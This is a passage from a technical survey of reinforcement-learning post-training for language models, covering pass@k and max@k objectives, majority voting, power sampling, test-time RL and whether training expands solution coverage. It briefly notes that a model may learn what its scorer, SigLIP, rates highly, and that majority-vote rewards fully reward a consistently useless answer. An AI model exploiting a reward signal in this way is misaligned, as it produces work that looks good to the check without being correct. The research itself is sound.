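Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to write programs in SVG, a text format for pictures made of shapes. A program that didn't render got a reward of 0. If it did render, an image model called SigLIP measured how well the picture matched the caption.

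Chen and colleagues then plotted best-of-n curves for versions of the model saved after 30, 120, 210, 300, 630 and 900 training steps, again using SigLIP's similarity score. The later versions scored higher than the 30-step version, but their lead shrank as $n$ grew. By fitting straight lines to the shrinking gaps, they estimated that the 30-step model would catch up once $n$ reached between $10^6$ and $10^8$ samples. They contrast this with the 100 to 1,000 samples reported for mathematics.

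These figures support only limited conclusions, because the starting model had already been trained for 30 steps and the crossing points are extrapolations. The crossing points also mark where the two models would tie with the same number of samples *each*. The starting model would need fewer samples to match a single answer from the later model, because the later model's own best-of-n score also rises with $n$. The scorer, SigLIP, was also the one used in training, so some of the lead could come from learning what SigLIP scores highly.

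Other measures suggest that the pictures did improve. On a test based on questions about the picture, the untrained model scored 0.325 and the fully trained one scored 0.596. A judge model's average rating for drawing the requested colours, positions and numbers of objects rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100.

One plausible reason sampling would struggle to catch up is that the programs grew longer during training and broke objects into more parts. In one example, a motorcycle went from four parts after 30 steps to eight after 900. If an early model gets each part right only occasionally, it will very rarely get all eight right in the same answer. Best-of-n needs a single sample with every part right, whereas training can raise the chance of getting each part right before the next group is sampled.

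## Training for, and replacing training with, repeated sampling

Ordinary group training raises the average reward of a single answer. Many systems sample several answers to a question and then pick or combine them, so their results depend on the whole set. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) writes the aim of improving the set's value as maximising $\mathbb{E}[F(x,y_1,\dots,y_k)]$, where $F$ is the value the system gets from the $k$ answers.

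Training for the best average answer and training for the best of several answers can favour different models. Suppose one approach to a programming task always passes half of the tests, while a riskier approach passes all of them 10% of the time and none otherwise. With one answer, the safe approach scores 0.5 and the risky one averages 0.1. If the system samples eight answers and keeps the best, the safe approach still scores 0.5, but the risky one averages $1-0.9^8\approx 0.57$.

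### The prompts that pass@k training favours

With right-or-wrong scores and a success rate of $p$, all $k$ answers fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Pass@k on that prompt is therefore $1-(1-p)^k$, and by the chain rule its gradient is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

Ordinary training is the case $k=1$, where every prompt has a weight of 1.

| Success rate $p$ | Weight at $k=1$ | Weight at $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|
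| 1% | 1 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 |

With $k=8$, prompts get more weight than in ordinary training if the model solves them less than about 26% of the time. Prompts it usually solves get almost no weight, because eight tries would nearly always include a success. GRPO's division by the spread also favours hard prompts, but it favours easy ones just as much.

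The weight is never negative, so on any single prompt, training for pass@k pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training. Nothing in the formula rewards variety as such. Variety pays when the model can't tell which approach a question needs. Suppose approach A solves 60% of a set of questions, approach B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart:

| Share of answers using A | Pass@1 | Pass@2 |
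|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 58% | 67% |
| 60% | 52% | 76% |

The best policy for one try always uses A, while the best policy for two tries uses A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the model starts out using A 90% of the time, a pass@2 update moves it toward B and lowers pass@1.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) analyse this conflict between prompts in general in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. Let $w(x)$ be the pass@k weight of prompt $x$, and let $a(x)$ be positive if improving on $x$ also raises average accuracy and negative if it lowers that accuracy. The inner product of the pass@k and pass@1 gradients is the average of $w(x)\,a(x)$ over prompts. If the prompts with large weights mostly have negative $a(x)$, this average is negative, and a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k while lowering pass@1.

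### Estimating pass@k from one group

A group of $G$ answers with $c$ correct suggests a simple estimate, $1-(1-c/G)^k$, but it is biased. The unbiased estimate is the share of all subsets of $k$ answers that contain a correct one:

$$1-\binom{G-c}{k}\Big/\binom{G}{k}$$

With one correct answer among eight and $k=4$, half of the subsets contain it, so the estimate is 0.5. The simple formula gives 0.41.

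Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, turn this into a training method for any $k$ up to $G$. In the version they use for their experiments, an answer's credit is the amount by which it raises the best score of each subset it belongs to, averaged over all subsets of size $k$. A correct answer raises a subset's best score only if the other $k-1$ answers are wrong, so its credit is $\binom{G-c}{k-1}/\binom{G}{k}$. For groups of eight, this gives:

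| Correct answers in the group | Credit for each, $k=4$ | Credit for each, $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

When $k$ equals the group size, as in an earlier method by Tang and colleagues, the model learns only from groups with exactly one success. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) notes that the gradient is then zero in most batches. With a smaller $k$, the model learns from more groups and the gradient estimate is less noisy.

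Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, also average over all subsets, but treat each subset as if it were an answer. A subset gets a reward of 1 if it contains a correct answer. They subtract the mean from these rewards and divide by the standard deviation, then give each answer the average advantage of the subsets that contain it. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, so the result is not an unbiased estimate of the pass@k gradient. In groups of 32 answers, the total absolute advantage is largest when 25% of the answers are correct for $k=8$, and when 50% are correct for $k=1$.

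### What the training gains and costs

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with sixteen answers per prompt, and tested each version on held-out problems. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Task and model | Trained for pass@1: pass@1 / pass@16 | Trained for pass@8: pass@1 / pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma 2 9B | 22.2% / 42.6% | 20.7% / 48.4% |
| Code, Gemma 2 9B | 37.7% / 61.0% | 35.8% / 71.9% |
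| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% / 72.8% | 63.6% / 79.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, Gemma 2 9B | 2.0% / 8.2% | 26.7% / 44.5% |

On mathematics and code, the model gained 6 to 11 points with sixteen tries and lost 2 to 4 points with one. Walder and Karkhanis avoided such a loss by training with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then switching to $k=1$. Their final model matched ordinary training at pass@1 and beat it at every larger $k$ they measured.

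The result was different on the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, where training for several tries also made single answers much better. Ordinary training stalled and only ever found a correct answer to 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% for pass@8 training.

Chen and colleagues found something similar on a collection of logic and number puzzles:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 / pass@k | Qwen2.5-32B, pass@1 / pass@k |
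|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% |
| Pass@1 | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% |

The smaller model improved most on cryptography puzzles, where its pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary training and 96.9% after both stages. The larger model already solved 95.8% of these puzzles after ordinary training, so it had far less room to improve. Pass@k training thus seems most useful when ordinary training stalls. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came simply from giving some wrong answers a positive reward. Performance fell when they randomly flipped the rewards of 10% to 50% of wrong answers, and it fell further as they flipped more.

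### Getting the same effect from single answers

If the main effect of pass@k training is to reweight prompts, a project could apply the weights directly. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove that for right-or-wrong scores this is exactly right. Take the KL-penalised objective with pass@k in place of the average reward. Its optimum is the same as that of ordinary KL-penalised training with the penalty weight

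$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x)=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

where $p^*$ is the success rate at the optimum. This rate depends only on the starting success rate $p_0$, $k$ and $\beta$, through the equation

$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1}=\beta\log\frac{p^*/(1-p^*)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the solutions for a hard and a middling prompt are:

| Success rate before | Ordinary optimum | Pass@8 optimum |
|---|---|---|
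| 1% | 7% | 20% |
| 50% | 88% | 52% |

On the hard prompt, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is 84% at the pass@8 optimum and 44% at the ordinary one. On the middling prompt, at least one of eight tries at 50% already succeeds more than 99% of the time, so a higher success rate per try hardly helps, but a user who gets only one answer would notice the difference between 88% and 52%.

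Matrenok and colleagues therefore estimate the initial model's success rate on each prompt once, from a set of its answers, and use that estimate to adjust the penalty or the reward. Training can then use single answers. They report that their method, KAPPO, matched a multi-answer pass@k method on mathematics and code with a fraction of the sampled answers. With graded scores, the penalty can't be set once per prompt, but a suitable transformation of the rewards still gives the same optimum.

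### The case against pass@k as a target

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a model but unsuitable for training one. If the model almost never solves a prompt, the weight is close to $k$, but it multiplies an estimate of zero because the sampled group contains no success. If the model nearly always solves the prompt, the weight is close to zero. Yu adds that as a model concentrates on one kind of solution, pass@k approaches pass@1 and the additional samples become redundant. He recommends methods that reward exploration directly.

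The first point is correct, but it applies equally to ordinary training. With a success rate of 0.1%, a group of sixteen answers contains a correct one less than 2% of the time, whatever $k$ is. The second point describes what pass@k training is meant to do, which is to put less effort into solved prompts. This suits a system that can check eight answers, but not one that returns a single answer. As Yu observes, the two gradients point the same way for each prompt separately, but the results on ARC-AGI-1 depend on how training divides its effort between prompts. His advice fits best when no group ever contains a correct answer, because reweighting can't help in that case.

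### Graded scores and max@k

When scores are graded, the counterpart of pass@k is *max@k*, the expected best score among $k$ answers. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, apply it to code, where the score is the share of tests passed. Following Walder and Karkhanis, they add up the best scores of all the subsets that contain an answer, divide by the total number of subsets, and use the result as that answer's reward. With four answers and $k=2$, there are six pairs:

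| Original score | Advantage, ordinary | New reward | Advantage, max@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.525 | 0.350 | −0.042 |
| 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.350 | −0.042 |
| 0.6 | +0.075 | 0.367 | −0.025 |
| 1 | +0.475 | 0.500 | +0.108 |

In both kinds of training, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. The answer that scored 0.6 is above average in ordinary training, but max@2 training makes it less likely because its new reward of 0.367 is below the new mean of 0.392. The useless answer and the half-right one now get the same reward.

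Bagirov and colleagues also extend the method to repeated updates on the same answers. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios of all $k$ answers in every subset, which takes too long to compute. They assume each ratio is close to 1 and keep only the first-order terms, so ratios of 1.02 and 1.03 give a factor of 1.05 instead of 1.0506.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with eight answers per problem and compared the new method with four others that target the best of several answers. Two of these reward only the top answer, subtracting either the group's mean or the second-best score. The other two use the subset rewards without the correction for repeated updates. The new method had the highest max@128 on four of five benchmarks. Its largest lead was on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, where it scored 71.0% against 67.3% for the next-best method.

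The new method's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was smaller. After the same number of updates, the new method had a max@128 of 71.8% on CodeContests and 61.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 70.1% and 60.8% for ordinary training. With a single answer, ordinary training was ahead by 3.1 points on CodeContests and 0.5 points on LiveCodeBench. With four passes through the data instead of one, ordinary training reached a max@128 of 62.7% on LiveCodeBench, so at least on these problems, training longer can improve max@128 as much as changing the objective.

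### Majority voting

*Majority voting*, also called self-consistency, chooses an answer without a scorer. The system samples several answers, extracts the final result from each, and returns the most common result.

If only two results are possible and the model gets the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with five answers and 79% with fifteen. If the model is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 21%. When wrong answers are spread over many results, voting can succeed even if the model is right less than half the time, because the right result only has to be the most common one. A vote among fifteen answers takes about fifteen times as much generation as one answer. Voting also requires results that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and two essays or proofs rarely match.

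### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du proposed *power sampling* in 2025 to get some of the benefit of reinforcement learning without training. It draws a complete answer $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)^\alpha$, where $\alpha>1$. With $\alpha=4$, an answer that is twice as likely as another under the original model becomes sixteen times as likely.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token's probabilities without regard to what follows. Suppose the model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Two endings are equally likely after A, and only one is possible after B, so the complete answers have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. A temperature of 1/4 makes A more likely at the first token, so the model gives the B answer only 16% of the time. With power sampling at $\alpha=4$, it gives the B answer 61% of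 the time, because that is the most likely complete answer.

No one can add up the powers of the probabilities of all possible answers, so the sampler repeatedly proposes a rewrite of part of the answer and accepts or rejects it according to how probable the two versions are. In the experiments in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the sampler works in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten proposals for each block, so a 3,072-token answer takes 160 proposals.

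Xiao and colleagues derive when sharpening helps. Let $P(\alpha)$ be the chance that a power sample is correct. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha}=P(1-P)\,\delta(\alpha)$$

where $\delta$ is the average log-probability of correct answers under the original model, minus that of wrong ones. More sharpening helps if the model finds correct answers likelier than wrong ones, and hurts otherwise. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the method returns the single likeliest answer, right or wrong. On 20 mathematics questions, the best exponent varied from question to question, and any fixed choice cost at least 13 points of accuracy on average compared with the best choice for each.

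Their *adaptive power sampling* starts at $\alpha=4$ and draws four answers. If the results that other samples agree with also tend to come from likelier answers, it raises $\alpha$; if they come from less likely answers, it lowers it. After at most twelve samples, it takes a majority vote among those drawn at the final exponent. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as follows:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
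|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling, $\alpha=4$ | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Adaptive power sampling | 81.4% | 62.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Adaptive sampling beat the trained model on all three benchmarks but used far more computation. Twelve full-length samples would take 1,920 proposals, while the trained model generates one answer. The comparison also lacks a plain majority vote among twelve ordinary or low-temperature answers, so it doesn't show how much sharpening adds to majority voting. On HumanEval, adaptive sampling scored 58.5% with a budget of four samples, too few to change the exponent, which is close to the 57.3% of fixed power sampling. With sixteen samples, it scored 64.6%. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, accounts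 for about three quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH500.

Power sampling can also supply the groups of answers for GRPO. For each training prompt, Xiao and colleagues tried three exponents and used the one that brought the success rate closest to 50%, where right and wrong answers are most evenly mixed. After nearly the same training time, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way scored 54.2% on MATH500, compared with 52.0% with ordinary groups. After 80 updates, the same number as the ordinary run, it scored 57.6%, but training took 41% longer.

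### Reading earlier answers

A vote uses only the final results of the answers, not their reasoning. A model can instead read several answers and write a new one, and group training can teach it to do so. The prompt contains the question and, say, four earlier answers. The model writes a group of merged answers, and a verifier scores them. After training, the system no longer needs the verifier. Unlike a vote, a model trained this way could side with a correct minority or combine the sound parts of two flawed solutions. But if most training prompts contain a correct majority, copying the majority earns nearly the full reward, so the training set has to include questions on which the majority is wrong. Each use requires generating four answers, reading them all, and writing a fifth.

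Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, study a sequential version of repeated sampling, in which a critic reads one answer at a time. One model writes a solution, and the critic, a second model, accepts it or explains what is wrong. If the critic rejects the solution, the first model tries again, for up to 20 rounds. The critic doesn't see a reference solution when a user asks a question, but Wu and Raghunathan trained it to give the feedback it would have given if it had seen one.

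On difficult mathematics problems, which Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time but at least once in 32 tries, the loop reached 27.4% accuracy with the trained critic and 20.6% with an untrained one. A single answer from Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, was right 17.8% of the time. The comparison between the critics is fairer because up to 20 rounds of criticism and rewriting can use far more compute than one answer from the larger model. On science questions of similar difficulty, the trained critic raised accuracy from 11.5% to 42.4%, while accuracy with an untrained one was 11.4%.

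Training the solver inside this loop also improved its first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan started from a model that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve, and rewarded it for a correct final answer after feedback. Its first-attempt accuracy on the difficult mathematics problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Continuing ordinary training for the same number of steps produced no gain.

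### Majority answers as rewards

Majority voting can also replace the verifier during training. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a model trains on questions without supplied answers, which can include the questions it has to answer. The method samples a group of answers, treats the most common result as correct, gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest, and applies the usual group update. If the model is right more often than not, training it towards the majority result can improve its single answers.

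The update has no way to correct a wrong majority. Suppose five of eight answers agree on the same wrong result and three are correct:

| | Advantage, verifier | Advantage, majority reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct answers | +1.29 | −1.29 |
| Five wrong answers | −0.77 | +0.77 |

These are GRPO's advantages, and the majority reward exactly reverses them. The next group will probably contain even fewer correct answers, so the error reinforces itself. The model's accuracy on a question can fall from 40% to 0%, even though training with a verifier could easily have taught the model to answer it.

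When the most common answer is wrong, it does less harm if few of the samples share it. If two of eight answers give the same wrong result and the other six give different wrong results, the rewards for those six are still accurate. The update makes those six answers less likely, but it also makes the shared wrong answer more likely.

Training only on questions where the sampled answers strongly agree removes many doubtful cases, but it keeps the mistakes the model makes consistently. The average reward doesn't reveal these mistakes, because it measures agreement and rises whether the answers are right or wrong. A model that gave the same useless answer every time would get the full reward. Detecting this failure requires a set of questions with known answers that are kept out of training.

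## Whether training adds solutions or concentrates on known ones

According to the sharpening claim, group training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers test this by drawing many answers per problem, often 256, from the model before and after training and comparing coverage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defines a growth in capacity as previously unsolved problems becoming solvable with the same number of samples. By this criterion, if accuracy rises while coverage stays level or falls, training has mainly shifted probability among answers the model could already produce.

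### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the first large test of this kind. Yue and colleagues won a runner-up award for best paper with it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They compared models before and after training with a verifier, mostly with GRPO:

| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
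|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models did better with one answer per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 answers per problem.

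An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the starting model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each with a success rate of 5%, and the trained model can solve 70, each with a success rate of 50%. With one answer per problem, the trained model solves 35% of the problems on average and the starting model solves 4%. The two are equal at about 41 answers, and with 256 the starting model solves 80% and the trained model 70%.

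Yue and colleagues concluded that current training of this kind doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning, and that the starting model sets the limit. They had several further reasons:

- On AIME 2024, nearly all the problems that the trained model solved were ones the starting model could also solve.
- When they trained one model with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, accuracy always stayed more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256.
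- During a longer run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.
- A model that had learned from the written solutions of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of samples.

For two AIME problems, they also computed the *perplexity* of the trained model's answers under the starting model, which is higher when the starting model assigns the tokens lower probability on average. The values matched those of the starting model's own more probable answers. This is weaker evidence than the coverage results, partly because it covers only two problems and partly because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. One decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%, so an answer can have ordinary perplexity and still contain a step that the starting model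 would almost never take.

Lower randomness explains only part of the loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied, token by token, as the starting model's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k sampled answers has the right final result, even if the reasoning is wrong. AIME results are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so unsound reasoning can reach the right one by chance. If this happens in 1% of a model's unsound attempts, 256 such attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one right result. Guessing can also favour the starting model because its wrong answers are more varied, whereas repeating the same wrong number amounts to a single guess.

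To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, the starting model had one for five out of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Lucky guesses are therefore a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though they could still account for individual problems.

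### Losses and gains in later runs

A single coverage figure doesn't show how many problems a model gained and lost. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) counted the two separately. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, using groups of six, and sampled 256 answers per problem on five mathematics benchmarks. On average, 6.3% of all problems went from solved to unsolved, and 5.4% went from unsolved to solved. Coverage therefore fell by only 0.9 points, from 64.0% to 63.1%, although the model lost about a tenth of the problems it could solve before.

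Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a similar crossing for Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma took this as a reason to cancel a longer run. But the test had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 amounts to one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B three times on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The table sets these results beside a programming test by Kim and colleagues:

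| Study and test | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@256, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 25.1% | 69.1% → 68.3% |
| Zhou, MATH500 | 34.5% → 74.1% | 96.2% → 97.2% |
| Kim and colleagues, MBPP | 42.3% → 56.7% | 91.5% → 85.6% |

Coverage sometimes rises. It rose slightly on MATH500, and in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) it rose from 94.5% to 96.9% while first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Across these runs, accuracy usually improved much more than coverage rose or fell.

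### How a common solution crowds out a rare one

Training can narrow the range of a model's solutions even when the scorer rewards every correct answer equally. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns from its own samples, so a correct answer that is already common receives more of the reinforcement and becomes even more common.

Take a problem with two correct solutions, A and B. The model writes A 30% of the time, B 10% of the time and something wrong 60% of the time. As in the model of partial credit by Shang and colleagues, let each answer have its own logit, which grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.6. A's logit grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Following these rates through training gives:

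| Total accuracy | Solution A | Solution B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 74% | 62% | 12% | 5 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 24 |

B becomes more likely at first, because both solutions gain probability from the wrong answers. Once few wrong answers remain, A gains probability from B. By the end, B is less likely than it was before training, although it received full reward every time the model wrote it. Dividing by the group's spread changes how fast this happens but not the path, since the division affects A and B alike.

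Losing B does no harm on this problem, because A works almost every time. But it can reduce coverage if B's method is the only one that works on another problem and the model now rarely tries it.

Kim and colleagues tracked such pairs of common and rare correct answers during training. The gap between the two answers' log-probabilities grew more with plain GRPO than with Kim and colleagues' method, which at intervals computes the update from slightly perturbed parameters to avoid solutions that depend on very precise parameter values. With this method, the share of problems lost fell from 6.3% to 2.8%, and the share gained rose from 5.4% to 6.3%.

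In theory, a KL penalty should prevent this narrowing, because the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at 3. In practice, Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty and got similar accuracy but much lower pass@128. In a single run with a stronger penalty, Zhou got a pass@256 of 70.3%, compared with 68.4% without one, but lost about a point of accuracy.

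### The problems a model rarely solves

Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by the starting model's success rate to find out where coverage disappears. The most revealing are *boundary* problems, which the starting model solves in only about 0.2% to 10% of attempts, but where a large set of samples often includes a correct answer.

GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary problems by an average of 39 points over three runs. On problems below that range, the trained model still found almost no correct answers. Zhou used separate sets of samples to sort the problems and to measure coverage. Otherwise, a problem placed in the boundary group because of one lucky answer would probably seem harder on the next test, even without training.

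The exact size of the loss is uncertain because Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems in the boundary group but 201 overall, and these counts can't both describe the same set of problems.

In Zhou's explanation, many groups on boundary problems contain no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the same parameters, and nothing keeps the rare correct solution from becoming less likely. If it becomes too unlikely before training reinforces it, it may never appear in a group again.

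To test this, Zhou had the starting model try each training problem eight times. If all eight answers were wrong, a penalty for drifting from the starting model replaced the usual GRPO update on that problem. Coverage of boundary problems then rose by about 2 points instead of falling by 39. On the Omni-MATH test, pass@1 was 29.0% instead of 25.1%, and pass@256 was 73.0% instead of 68.3%.

Leaving the hard problems out of training reduced the loss on boundary problems to 12 points, though Zhou ran this only once. If all the damage came from updates on other problems, leaving out the hard ones shouldn't have helped this much. Some of the damage may come from GRPO's occasional updates on the hard problems.

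### Overtraining

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most updates can't increase coverage at all. Suppose one of eight answers is correct, which suggests a success rate of 1/8. At that rate, the chance that 256 answers all fail is

$$\left(\tfrac78\right)^{256}\approx 1.4\times10^{-15}$$

Pass@256 on this problem is already practically 100%, so more training on it can make the model more accurate but can't add to coverage. The training also continues to concentrate probability on the favoured solutions. Yuan and colleagues call such updates *overtraining* with respect to pass@256.

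Eight answers give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A problem with a true rate of 0.5% will sometimes produce a success in eight tries, but its pass@256 is about 72% and can still improve. A problem with a rate of 5% will produce no success in eight tries about two thirds of the time, even though 256 tries would almost certainly solve it. Yuan and colleagues account for this uncertainty by assuming that all success rates are equally likely before any answers are sampled. Under that assumption, a small gain in the success rate adds about 33 times as much to pass@256 for a problem with no successes in eight tries as for a problem with one.

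They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight answers per problem. The share of training weight on problems with seven or eight correct answers rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth epoch, the model continued to improve on its training problems but hardly improved on others:

| | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
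| Success rate on training problems | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| Pass@1, Minerva and OlympiadBench | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256, Minerva and OlympiadBench | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Over the last 15 epochs, accuracy rose 0.4 points while coverage fell 4.6 points on these two benchmarks. This comparison is useful whatever caused the drop in coverage, because anyone can stop training earlier.

Yuan and colleagues then updated the model only on problems with a particular number of correct answers in the group. Training only on problems with no correct answers in the group raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct answers produced progressively larger declines.

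The zero-success version could not have used GRPO, because GRPO gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero. Yuan and colleagues used a reward of −1 for each wrong answer, without a group baseline, so the model learned only what to avoid. This can still help it find a correct answer. Suppose it writes one wrong answer 60% of the time, another 39% and the correct one 1%. If training halves the weight of the first and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the correct answer rises to 1.4% and the other wrong answer to 56%. As Xu and colleagues note, learning from mistakes alone works only if the model already gives good solutions enough probability.

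Zhou's results only partly fit this account. In the protected runs, coverage rose above the starting model's even though training continued on problems the model could already solve. Updates on solved problems therefore don't have to reduce coverage, at least if something limits how much the model changes on the hard ones.

### New solutions behind a falling total

Yuan and colleagues also argue that a fall in total coverage doesn't rule out new abilities. On three benchmarks with 976 problems in all, the starting model solved 711 at least once in 256 tries. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, the total had fallen by 114, because the model had lost 152 of those problems but gained 38 of the 265 it hadn't solved before.

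Some of these changes are due to chance. Suppose a model's success rate on a problem hasn't changed, and only one of the 512 answers from the two tests combined is correct. That answer is equally likely to come from either test, so a single success after training is weak evidence of learning. If five answers were correct instead, the probability that all five came from the second test would be about 3%.

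| | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 152 |
| At least two correct answers in the test that solved it | 17 | 91 |
| At least five correct answers in the test that solved it | 3 | 32 |

The losses are much better supported than the gains. There were 265 initially unsolved problems, so even a few gains with five correct answers could be partly luck. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if any of its boxed results matched. More of these problems were solved at some point during training, 134 of them in at least one of six tests, but only 11 ever had five or more correct answers in a test.

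Yuan and colleagues used this analysis to design a method that gives most of the weight to problems with few or no successes. Its pass@256 equalled or exceeded the starting model's on all four benchmarks, but its pass@1 was 0.9 to 2.5 points below the best competing method's. They ran each method only once, on one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Training on hard problems alone

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer evidence on hard problems from ordinary GRPO. They removed MATH problems that the model still couldn't solve after training, divided the rest by difficulty, and trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps. Pass@128 was as follows:

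| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage much better than training on easy ones, but the improvements over the starting model are too small to prove that the model learned new solutions. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run to 2,048 steps, total coverage fell and the model began to fail on easier problems. But coverage of problems the starting model had never solved rose steadily, and by more than in the run on all problems. Lucky sampling should help both runs about equally, so the difference between them is better evidence of new solutions than a raw count of gains.

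They also measured how far this kind of training moves a model by comparing each trained model with a straight-line extrapolation from its starting point. The KL divergence between the two was 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained with GRPO or DAPO, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on written solutions. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions expands coverage while reinforcement learning does not. But the models also differed in their training data and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

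### Longer and broader training

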